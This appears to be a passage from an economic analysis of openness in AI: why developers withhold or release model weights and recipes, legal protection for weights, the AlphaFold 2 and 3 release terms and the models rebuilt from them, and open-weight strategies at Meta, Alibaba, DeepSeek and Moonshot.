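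GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. "Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners," OpenAI's paper on the model, gave its dimensions, the number of words it was trained on and the mixture of sources, about 60 percent of which was filtered web pages. OpenAI never identified two collections of books that supplied 16 percent of the mixture. Customers could use the model only through an API. OpenAI said that the revenue would pay for research, that few organizations could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off people who misused it. It had set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft that July.

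For less than three years, OpenAI roughly followed the old arrangement of open research and closed products. Other researchers could read the finding and build on it, but they could not examine the weights, and OpenAI sold the product.

The GPT-4 report of March 2023 was about a hundred pages long and mostly covered the model's test scores and risks. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer trained on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned using human feedback. It declined to give the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4." Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly. He also said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side," though he expected that to change.

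### How secrecy spread from the weights to the recipe

A company can publish a paper and keep the weights, but the paper may help a rich competitor make weights just as good. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT, a family of models that followed GPT-3's design up to the full 175 billion weights, and said it aimed to match GPT-3 in size and performance. Meta trained the largest version on 992 Nvidia processors over about two months and offered the weights to researchers on request. Neither the two Brown graduates nor most universities could have afforded that training.

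Suppose a company earns $20 million a month from a model until a competitor has one as good. Catching up takes the competitor 18 months from scratch, but only 10 if the company publishes its recipe. Publishing therefore costs the company eight months of earnings, or $160 million. Credit for being first makes hiring easier and impresses investors, but publishing pays off only if those benefits are worth more than $160 million. For Google in 2017, the monthly earnings at stake were close to zero, because it sold no access to models of this kind.

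A small amount of information can save a competitor a great deal of money. In March 2022 Google's DeepMind laboratory published a study of how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model is trained on. DeepMind found that a model does best with about 20 tokens per weight. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight.

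Using the same computing power as GPT-3 means keeping *N* × *D*, the number of weights times the number of training tokens, at 175 billion × 300 billion. Setting *D* = 20*N* then gives a model with about 51 billion weights, trained on about a trillion tokens. By DeepMind's estimate, this smaller model would be better than GPT-3, and it would need less than a third of the computing each time someone used it. Anyone who had read both papers could work this out in a few minutes. A year later, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, computing power and data, the figures needed for the same calculation.

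A company that publishes a recipe cannot treat academic and commercial users differently, as the repository that supplied DuPont's mice did. University researchers, who mostly lack the computing power to make a competing model, read the same paper as Google and Meta. To keep its recipe from a few rich competitors, a company must also keep it from all the researchers who would only have checked it or learned from it.

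There were both safety and competitive reasons to withhold GPT-4's recipe, so the decision alone does not show which mattered more. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that some observers pointed to the timing, since secrecy arrived along with economically useful models. Sutskever's ranking of competition above safety supports them. But the safety argument still has some merit, because anyone with enough money could use a published recipe to build a dangerous model, even if the weights were withheld.

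OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid copyright suits, though it did not give this as a reason. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that a developer that documents its data and methods is easier for copyright owners to sue than one that treats them as trade secrets. Programmers had already sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub in November 2022 over a coding assistant trained on public code.

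Other companies soon began to disclose less too. In April 2022 Google published the size of its PaLM model (540 billion weights) and a breakdown of its training text. Its report on PaLM 2 in May 2023 omitted the size and gave much less detail about the text. The Washington Post reported that month that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told his staff in February to share papers only after Google had turned the work into products, a policy Google DeepMind later made more formal. In October 2023 researchers at Stanford scored ten leading developers on a hundred measures of transparency. Azoulay and colleagues report that the best score was 54 and a typical one was 37.

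### What the law protects

Biologists could publish a discovery and still own it because they had patented it. To publish its recipe safely, an AI company would need a similar right. In the United States, it probably has no such right in the weights and only a narrow one in the recipe.

Copyright in model weights is doubtful because it requires a human author. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, compare the people who train a model to a customer who commissions a painting. The trainers choose the data and the method, but an automatic process sets each of the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, which arguably describes the weights, since they only turn an input into an output.

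The best counterargument is that copyright protects compiled programs, which people can't read either. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiled program is a translation of something a person wrote, and weights are not. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and settings for weights is enough to make someone their author. It adds that if weights are a compressed copy of the training text, the text's copyright would extend to them, which would help novelists and newspapers more than AI companies.

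No US court has squarely decided whether copyright protects model weights, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a legal guide that the law firm Sidley Austin updated in September. Meta came close to testing the question after the weights of its LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. It sent copyright notices to websites that hosted copies, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices. Europe, unlike the United States, has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment, and the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2024) has raised the question of whether weights qualify.

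Patents cannot cover the weights either, because American law does not allow patents on a bare list of numbers. A new training method may qualify, but the inventor has to improve the machine learning itself. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, ruled in Recentive v. Fox that applying established machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough, and in December the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Patent Office has become more welcoming since the Federal Circuit's ruling, though courts can still strike down the patents it grants. In September 2025 its Appeals Review Panel threw out a ruling that a machine-learning invention was not eligible for a patent, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) describes the office's attitude as more favorable than it had been in years.

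Even a valid patent on a training method would be hard to enforce. Roche could see which laboratories bought the enzyme for PCR, whereas a company trains its models inside its own data center, and competitors see only the models' answers. The patent owner would have to suspect infringement, sue, and hope that the court made the other company disclose its methods. Patents also seem slow compared with the field, since the Transformer patent took 28 months. Azoulay and colleagues compare patents in this area to lottery tickets, cheap to hold and occasionally valuable. Applicants must also describe the invention. As Chambers notes, the Patent Office's appeal board has rejected a claim that did not disclose its algorithm and upheld one that named the type of model, its inputs and the way it was trained. A company that wants a strong patent must therefore publish much of its training method.

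The remaining protection is trade secret law, which covers information that is valuable because it is not generally known, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This includes weights, data and training know-how, even knowledge of what did not work, and the protection has no time limit. But it does not stop others from discovering the same thing independently, and a company loses it for anything it publishes, such as a training recipe.

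Contracts fill part of the gap in legal protection. To prevent distillation, OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models. However, Henderson and Lemley point out that the terms bind only people who accepted them, and that a competitor may collect answers customers have posted online. Harvard's patent covered every OncoMouse, however a laboratory had obtained it, but no American right clearly covers every copy of a model's weights in the same way.

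### Staff moves and rediscovery

Trade secrets in AI leak quickly, because the people who know them change jobs. "Attention Is All You Need", the Transformer paper, had eight authors, and by August 2023 all of them had left Google. One had gone to OpenAI, and others had founded companies that built models. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, lists Tom Brown first and Dario Amodei last. Both left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still forbids departing employees to take documents with them, but they remember which experiments failed.

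Azoulay and colleagues think that knowing how to choose settings and rescue a failing training run matters more than the published science, which any good graduate student learns. People learn these skills by working beside someone who has them, just as gene splicing in its early years spread largely through people who had trained with its pioneers. Meta's OPT team gave outsiders an unusual view of this work when it published the log of its training run, which had at least 35 manual restarts, many of them after hardware failures. Published recipes were never complete, so withholding them matters less to an experienced competitor than the lead-time example suggests. A competitor who hires two or three people with these skills may not need the paper or the 10 months.

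Competitors can also work out the same methods independently, as GPT-2's imitators did, because researchers in different laboratories have mostly had the same training and read the same older papers. They can also learn from a product's existence that its approach works, which saves them from spending money on the wrong one. OpenAI kept secret how it built GPT-4, but anyone who used GPT-4 could see that a much larger and better-trained Transformer was worth paying for.

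Leaks of this kind help competition by keeping any one company from staying ahead for long, but they do much less for science. An engineer who changes jobs takes her knowledge to a company that can pay her, and she usually signs a new confidentiality agreement there. In 2020 a graduate student could look up how much text GPT-3 was trained on and where most of it came from. Three years later, engineers at several competing companies had a fair idea of the same facts about GPT-4, but a graduate student had to rely on rumors.

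## Protein-prediction models from open release to restricted weights, 2021 to 2026

In July 2021, a year after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 without releasing its weights, Google's DeepMind laboratory gave away AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind introduced its successor, AlphaFold 3, in May 2024 without releasing the code or weights. Because the same laboratory built both models for the same science, comparing them is close to a controlled test of how a developer's release terms change as a model becomes more commercially valuable.

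A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order. Every two years, laboratories compete to predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet released, and the organizers treat a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to an experiment. Winning teams rarely averaged above 40 through 2016, but AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

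### What DeepMind gave away

In 2021, DeepMind published the AlphaFold 2 method in *Nature* and released the code for running the model under a license that allows commercial use. With the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), it opened a database of 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. By July 2022 the database held more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every known protein. EMBL-EBI's *License and Disclaimer* allows both companies and academics to use the data if they give credit.

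The weights at first came with a stricter license that allowed only noncommercial use. DeepMind dropped that condition in early 2022. Google DeepMind's *Releases*, a log of changes to the program, notes that the weights stayed the same. The new file is dated January 19, 2022, in Alvarez's *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*, a copy of the change.

By then Google's parent company, Alphabet, had founded Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that designs drugs. Demis Hassabis runs both. Alphabet therefore already had a drug business to protect when it loosened AlphaFold 2's terms, but it probably gave up little, because anyone could download the predictions and a protein's shape alone is only an early step toward a drug. DeepMind also never released the training code, so AlphaFold 2 was not fully open. Academics in the OpenFold project wrote their own training code from the paper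 and retrained the model.

### Research after AlphaFold 2

Hill and Stein measured the effect on follow-on research using difference-in-differences, with proteins whose structures were already known as the comparison group. By mid-2021 experimenters had found the structures of about 8 percent of the 570,000 proteins in SwissProt, a database in which trained biologists link important proteins to the papers about them. A prediction added little for those proteins, but for most of the others it was the first structure anyone had seen. Hill and Stein counted the papers on each protein from 2017 to 2024, leaving out those that mainly reported a structure.

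Research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the rise had reached 35 to 40 percent. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. Only about 2 percent of all the papers cited AlphaFold in 2024, but papers on the previously unsolved proteins cited it about 50 percent more often than the rest. This difference makes it less likely that something other than AlphaFold caused the rise.

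The estimate is relative, however, and could come partly from scientists switching subjects. Before 2021 each solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as an unsolved one, so the small group of solved proteins accounted for roughly half of all the papers. If scientists moved a tenth of their papers on solved proteins to unsolved ones, the solved group would have 0.9 times as many papers as before and the unsolved group 1.1 times as many. The estimate would then be 1.1 / 0.9 = 1.22, a rise of 22 percent with no additional research. Hill and Stein describe their result as a shift in the direction of research, toward proteins that few people had studied.

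Experimenters kept depositing about as many new structures as before in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where journals require them to put their results, and many used AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point for interpreting their measurements. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of the chain AlphaFold 2 predicts with confidence. For proteins it predicts confidently from end to end, deposits rose by 41 percent, but the number of first structures of previously unsolved proteins did not rise. Laboratories mostly returned to proteins that had already been solved, to see them in other shapes or attached to other molecules. Mohnen and Gans worry that the archive will become less varied, because laboratories have little reason to consider what data the next model will need for training.

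Hill and Stein found no increase in published tests of possible drugs on the newly predicted proteins, though the estimate is imprecise and drug companies keep much of this work private. Both studies measure the value of having a prediction, but not the effect of the license, because DeepMind gave the predictions to everyone.

### AlphaFold 3 and the open letter

AlphaFold 3 predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so a chemist can use such a prediction to judge a possible drug before making it. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 428 pairs of a protein and a small molecule, counting a prediction as correct if it placed the small molecule within two ångströms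 (about the width of an atom) of its measured position. AlphaFold 3 did far better than the standard programs, even though those programs used information from the measured structure. The authors worked at both DeepMind and Isomorphic.

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper with detailed pseudocode, which describes the program's steps but cannot be run. Other scientists could use the model only through a website, for noncommercial purposes. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that the site allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although a central claim of the paper was that the model could predict how such molecules attach to proteins. At ten a day, repeating the test on 428 protein-molecule pairs would have taken 43 days even if the site had accepted every molecule. One signer,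 Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal normally expects authors to share code but allows exceptions and considers "the potential implications for biosecurity." When it makes an exception, it asks for a substitute such as pseudocode.

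Biosecurity is a weak explanation for the terms that followed, since they distinguish users by commercial status, not by the danger they pose. A better defense of the journal is that a strict rule might have left everyone without a description of the method. Wankowicz and colleagues thought this much disclosure suited an announcement on a company website, and they were still right that a reviewer who cannot run a program has to take its accuracy largely on trust.

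More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. After the first 500 signatures, the developers promised to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months, and they did so on November 11, 2024.

### Four groups rebuild the model

By then other groups were well on the way to having their own versions.

| Model | Maker | Published | Accuracy, according to its makers | License for the weights |
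|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024, after 4 months | 77 percent correct on protein and small-molecule pairs, against 76 percent for AlphaFold 3 | Noncommercial at first, then any use |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024, after 6 months | About equal to AlphaFold 3 | Any use |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | January 2025, after 8 months | About equal to AlphaFold 3 | Any use |
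| OpenFold3 | The OpenFold consortium | October 2025, after 17 months | A preview, not yet equal for every kind of molecule | Any use |

Developers tend to choose tests that favor their own models. FoldBench, a broader comparison from 2025, found AlphaFold 3 still the most accurate on most tasks, but the gap was small enough for chemists to use the rebuilt models instead. The Boltz team also released its training code and data, and estimated that it had needed about a quarter of AlphaFold 3's computing time.

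Wankowicz and colleagues had warned that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and it did. That was fast for reproducing a commercial secret, because the rebuilders had a full description of the method, needed only moderate computing power, and could get the same public training data. A group that wanted to rebuild GPT-4 had neither the method nor the data. The Protein Data Bank's roughly 130,000 distinct protein structures, part of AlphaFold 3's training data, would have cost about $13 billion to determine at $100,000 each, and no company could have replaced them quickly.

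Withholding the weights therefore gave Alphabet a lead of roughly half a year over capable competitors. It also made several teams pay to train a model that already existed. Their work produced better training programs and some improvements, but much of it was duplication that the priority rule normally discourages.

Companies had a particular reason to support a free version because DeepMind's terms excluded them. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported that Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, is an executive at the drug company Psivant Therapeutics. A company that needs a tool but does not plan to sell it gains from sharing the cost with its rivals, much as IBM gained from paying for free software.

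### What Isomorphic keeps

Isomorphic's later models are much harder to rebuild. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug design engine that it said more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test involving proteins and small molecules. The announcement offered "a glimpse at a subset" of what the system could do, and Isomorphic has kept the engine private.

IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule will attach to a protein, which helps chemists decide which molecules are worth making, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The Boltz team had added a similar estimate to its free model in June 2025, and outsiders can test it on any protein they like. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！* (2026), when Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, reviewed the company's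 first five years in autumn 2026, one of the main examples was a protein identified only as "Target D," so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

Isomorphic Labs earns money by designing drugs for partners, including Eli Lilly and Novartis, and hopes to earn more from its own drugs. On November 17 it announced a $5 billion investment, bringing the total from its three announced rounds to $7.7 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It was still preparing for its first clinical trials, so investors were paying for a lead in research that had not yet produced a drug on the market.

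A company that sells drugs has less need to hide its model than one that sells the model's predictions. Patents protect a drug well even after its formula is public, so Isomorphic could publish IsoDDE and still own every molecule it had already patented. But it would lose its advantage in finding new ones, because competitors could use the model to search the same proteins and file patents first. Being first to a good molecule can be worth billions of dollars, far more than scientific credit for the model.

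Google DeepMind still publishes methods and shares weights with academics. Elofsson recorded in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that AlphaFold 3's code first came with a noncommercial license. Google DeepMind's current notice (2024) allows anyone to use the code, including commercially, but keeps separate terms for the weights. DeepMind has applied similar terms to AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. Alphabet has in effect restored the old division between open research and closed products by putting each in a different company, but the newest drug-design methods are on the closed side, at Isomorphic.

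### Academic-only weights

The license for AlphaFold 3's weights serves a university biologist fairly well. Boston University tells its researchers to fill in a form with a Google email address and the university's web address, and to expect a reply within hours or days. With the weights, they can run as many predictions as their computers allow, test the model on new molecules and publish the results. This is much better than using the AlphaFold Server website. Access to the weights took six months to arrive, whereas the agreements on DuPont's mice took years.

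The terms on the *AlphaFold 3* request form prohibit any commercial activity, including research on behalf of a company. Users may not share the weights outside their own organization or train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions, which rules out distillation. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* go further, forbidding medical use and nearly all training of other models. EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement* likewise restricts the weights of ESM3, a model for designing proteins, to noncommercial organizations.

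This kind of license excludes both Pfizer and a two-person biotechnology company, although the small company is much less of a threat to Isomorphic. It also complicates projects that are partly academic and partly commercial, which are common in biology now that universities routinely patent discoveries and professors start companies. Suppose a laboratory uses AlphaFold 3 to choose a molecule in 2025 and wants to found a company around it in 2027. The prediction was legitimate academic work at the time, but the terms forbid using it in connection with commercial activity. Monash University's *AlphaFold 3*, a guide for users of its computers, advises projects that have or may have commercial interests to get legal advice. The university supplies the software and reference data but makes researchers obtain the weights themselves, so that they understand the limits.

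AlphaFold 3's terms are clearer than DuPont's claim on later products, but they leave less room to negotiate, because Alphabet has little reason to sell permission to a company that competes with Isomorphic. As with the mice, the terms may mostly deter newcomers with unusual ideas. But a scientist worried about the terms can now use Boltz for free, so the harm is limited to any accuracy she loses by switching.

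DeepMind can check who applies for the weights, but it cannot easily see how people use or share them afterward. A student can copy the weights in minutes and take them to her next job, whereas the Jackson Laboratory had to ship a mouse to each customer. A prediction is a list of atomic positions, which a company could claim came from another model. The license probably works best against large drug companies, whose lawyers will not risk a dispute over the origin of a valuable drug. Smaller companies have less to lose by violating it, but they have had less reason to do so since late 2024, because the rebuilt models are free and legal to use.

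## Free weights as a business strategy, 2023 to 2026

Drug companies helped pay for free protein models because they wanted to use the models, not sell them. Companies that build language models have also released weights, sometimes while selling access to the same models.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta failed to stop the copying, and in July it released Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download and nearly any company could use in a product for free. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice Meta's largest rivals, needed its permission.

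The leak showed how quickly outsiders could build on a good model. Within weeks, Stanford researchers had used LLaMA to make Alpaca, which followed instructions, and a group from several universities had made a chatbot called Vicuna. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer complained that open developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Azoulay and colleagues found that by the end of the year, 30 percent of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on LLaMA or its direct descendants. But the companies that sold access do not seem to have suffered, and ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November.

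Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended releasing the company's model weights for free in a July 2024 essay, writing that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model." Meta made nearly all its money from advertising, so giving the weights away cost it little revenue.

### The prediction of a "rogue" giant

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj had Meta in mind when they tried to predict how competition in AI would develop. Applying Teece's ideas, they thought secrecy protected the leading companies for the time being but would not keep newcomers out for good, because staff move between companies.

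They expected the leaders to stay ahead anyway, because a rival would need six complementary assets:

- computing power and software for training
- the capacity to run a model for millions of customers
- safety testing and procedures that satisfy regulators
- tests for comparing models, which the leading companies help to write
- training data that is not public
- feedback from users, which can improve the model

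Computing power was the most obvious barrier. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of 2024, which would have cost about $10 billion at retail prices. Running a model is also expensive. Azoulay and colleagues cite an informal estimate that OpenAI may spend more each week running ChatGPT than it spent training GPT-4. They also thought strict safety rules would favor companies that already had testing teams, much as European privacy law helped the largest suppliers of web services. They were least sure whether feedback from users was a barrier.

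Azoulay and colleagues expected a few large companies to control foundation models, while start-ups built applications on top of them, as app developers do for phones. They thought the best hope for openness was a "rogue" giant that released its models to weaken its rivals. Such a company could bring outsiders' improvements into its own products and sell services that work with the free model. It might also attract researchers who want their work to be public, and gain influence over technical standards. They doubted that Meta would keep releasing its models under competitive pressure.

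### The main releases

| Model | Maker | Weights public from | License | Where the maker's money came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Meta | March 2023, by leak | Research only | Advertising |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | Free except for the largest companies | Advertising |
| Qwen, a series | Alibaba | August 2023 | Mostly any use | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Any use | The hedge fund that owned it |
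| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | Any use | Subscriptions and API access to closed models |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Large hosting companies need an agreement | Investors, subscriptions and API access |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 2026 | Large hosting companies need an agreement | Advertising |

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. A week later, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of its market value in one day. Investors seem to have feared that good models would need fewer chips. Spolsky's argument about complements could have led them to expect more demand for chips instead, since people who get a model for free have more money left for the chips to run it.

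Alibaba gives away many of its Qwen models and charges companies that want it to run the models for them. By August 2026 developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss two days before it launched GPT-5, its new flagship, whose weights it kept private.

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, went further by releasing its best model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. It began selling access to the model on July 16, 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, in Scientific American, reported that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days because it did not have enough computing capacity. It still released the weights on July 27 as planned, along with a technical report and some of its training software.

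Releasing weights costs a company in Moonshot's position less than it seems to. Suppose the company has enough computers to serve 100,000 subscribers, and 150,000 people want to subscribe. If the release sends 40,000 of them to other suppliers, the remaining 110,000 are still more than the company can serve, so it loses no sales.

The license for K3 also guards against what Amazon did to Elastic. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes terms under which a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot's previous license, from July 2025, required only that very large users display the model's name. On the day of the release, Willison found seven companies offering K3 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Most charged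 the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The matching prices suggest that hosts were paying Moonshot, since competition would probably have pushed prices down otherwise, but the hosts may simply have copied its price list.

### When it pays to give a model away

Under Lerner and Tirole's test for releasing source code, which also applies to weights, the gain elsewhere has to exceed the lost sales of access. In an example with invented numbers, Firm A earns $8 billion a year by selling access to its model and would gain $0.5 billion elsewhere by releasing the weights. Firm B earns $0.2 billion from access and would gain $0.6 billion. If a release destroyed all revenue from access, Firm A would lose a net $7.5 billion and so stays closed, while Firm B would gain a net $0.4 billion and so releases its weights.

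In practice many customers would keep paying for access because they would rather not run a large model themselves. Firm A breaks even if the release costs it 0.5 / 8 = 6.25 percent of its access revenue, so it would have to be confident of losing less than that. Firm B comes out ahead even if it loses all its access revenue.

Firm B may change its mind if its model becomes popular. If its access revenue grows to $2 billion while the gain elsewhere stays at $0.6 billion, a release pays only if it costs less than 30 percent of that revenue. If cloud companies took 40 percent by hosting the free weights, the release would lose Firm B $0.2 billion a year. If a license like Moonshot's cut that loss to 15 percent of access revenue, the firm would instead gain $0.3 billion a year.

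Even Firm A might release a small or outdated model. If that model brings in only $0.3 billion of the $8 billion, giving it away gains the firm $0.2 billion before any lost sales of its other models. The release is profitable as long as those losses stay below about 2.6 percent of the remaining $7.7 billion. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss alongside a closed GPT-5 fits this pattern.

### Meta closes its best model

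Meta abandoned its policy of releasing weights in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark without them and offered API access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this made the model more proprietary than the ones Meta's rivals sold. Meta hoped to open later versions, and it soon began selling access more widely. Zuckerberg described other laboratories' pricing as "very extreme," with very high margins. *Meta Sparks A Price War* pointed out that Meta and Google can cover the cost of their models from advertising, while laboratories that depend on subscriptions and API access cannot.

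On August 10 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg published a long essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and urging Washington to support American open models (Fortune, 2026). Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Ars Technica expected them within weeks (*With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026), but Meta took about two months to release them.

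Before Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, it introduced a better model and kept it closed. *Muse Wonder* (2026), dated October 12, announced that the new model was available through an API and Meta's coding tool, with a stronger version reserved for the tool's subscribers. Three days later, Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Muse Spark Open is the August model with extra safety training, which Meta added because people who download the weights run them without the safeguards in Meta's own services. By October, Meta had also already built Muse Spark 1.3.

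Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance. The license for Muse Spark Open suggests that money mattered too. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reported that developers may adapt the model and build it into their own software for free. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months, the same threshold as Moonshot's. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the license prohibits use in the military and critical infrastructure.

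Llama 2's license was aimed at a few giant competitors. The new license covers companies that would otherwise sell the model in competition with Meta, which had started selling access itself and could now lose sales to them.

### How the prediction held up

Azoulay and colleagues were right that secrecy would not keep newcomers out for long. DeepSeek and Moonshot both built strong models without a published recipe for GPT-4 or its successors. But Azoulay and colleagues expected newcomers to end up building applications, and Moonshot built one of the best foundation models in the world. The complementary assets were a weaker barrier to building a model than to earning money from it. Moonshot could train K3 but could not supply everyone who wanted to subscribe, so part of the business went to companies with more computers.

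Open releases also continued between April and August 2026, when Meta had closed its best model and had not yet released Muse Glimmer. In that period Moonshot released K3, and the American start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling. Nvidia, which released the Nemotron models, profits from chips, and Alibaba profits from cloud computing. Both own a complementary asset that becomes more valuable when good models are free. Azoulay and colleagues' reasoning explains this well, although they applied it mainly to Meta. Several large companies have the same reason to undercut the sellers of closed models, and they can do so without acting together.

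Moonshot's decision to release its weights is harder to explain, because it owns no comparable asset and depends partly on selling access to its models. One likely reason is that many foreign companies will not send their data to a Chinese supplier but will run a Chinese model on computers they control. A release brings Moonshot attention in those markets, and the license may bring it fees from companies that host the model.

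### How open a seller should be

The example of Firm A and Firm B treats release as a yes-or-no choice and ignores what customers learn by using a model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, built a mathematical model that includes both. Its main characters are an established developer that sells access to its AI model, a rival developer that arrives later, and a business customer. The customer is a company that adapts an AI model and turns it into a product, as Cursor does with coding tools. Their choices come in this order:

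1. The established developer sets a high or a low fee for each use and decides how open to be. Openness includes documentation and tools as well as weights.
2. The customer decides how much work to put into adapting the AI model. More work makes a better product, which people use more.
3. The rival arrives with a low fee and full openness. The customer either stays or switches, and adapts whichever AI model it has chosen.

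Openness makes the established developer's AI model cheaper to adapt, so the customer does more work with it and pays more fees. But the customer can reuse some of the published tools and settings with the rival's model, which makes it easier to leave. Experience helps the developer keep the customer, who learns how one model behaves and would lose some of that knowledge by switching. Xu and colleagues call this effect of experience the data flywheel.

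In symbols, *θ* is what the customer earns from each use of its product, *w* is the fee, *c* measures how costly adaptation is, and *η* (eta) is openness, with zero as the minimum. The customer's best amount of work in the first period is

*Q* = (1 + *η*)(*θ* − *w*) / 2*c*.

The flywheel's strength is *k*. When the later fees and openness are the same, the customer stays if *kQ* is at least *η*, meaning that its experience saves it at least as much as the published material would save it with the rival.

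The next table uses one set of values from the paper: *θ* = 5, *c* = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. The developer picks the fee and openness that give it the highest profit over both periods.

| Strength of flywheel, *k* | Strategy | First fee | Openness | Customer's first work, *Q* | Customer's later choice | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Switches | 7.81 |
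| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Stays | 7.92 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | Stays | 9.49 |

With a weak flywheel, keeping the customer would cost too much, so the developer publishes everything and charges the high fee while the customer stays. The customer does 2.5 × 2.5 / 2 = 3.125 units of work, and *kQ* is only 0.31, far below 1.5, so the customer leaves. With a stronger flywheel, the developer can keep the customer, but only by publishing much less. With a very strong one, a low fee leads the customer to do so much work that it stays even though the developer publishes nearly everything.

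Two sellers may therefore be equally open, one because it expects to lose its customers and the other because it expects to keep them. An outsider cannot tell which is which from the release alone, though the price is a clue.

Xu and colleagues also found that a law requiring full openness can backfire, which they call the openness trap. In the last row of the table, the developer can no longer keep the customer under such a law, so it raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and the customer's first-period work falls from 5.42 to 3.13. Second-period work rises slightly, from 13.6 to 14.1, because the rival is easier to adopt. The total benefit to the companies and users falls from 158.7 to 154.2, about 3 percent.

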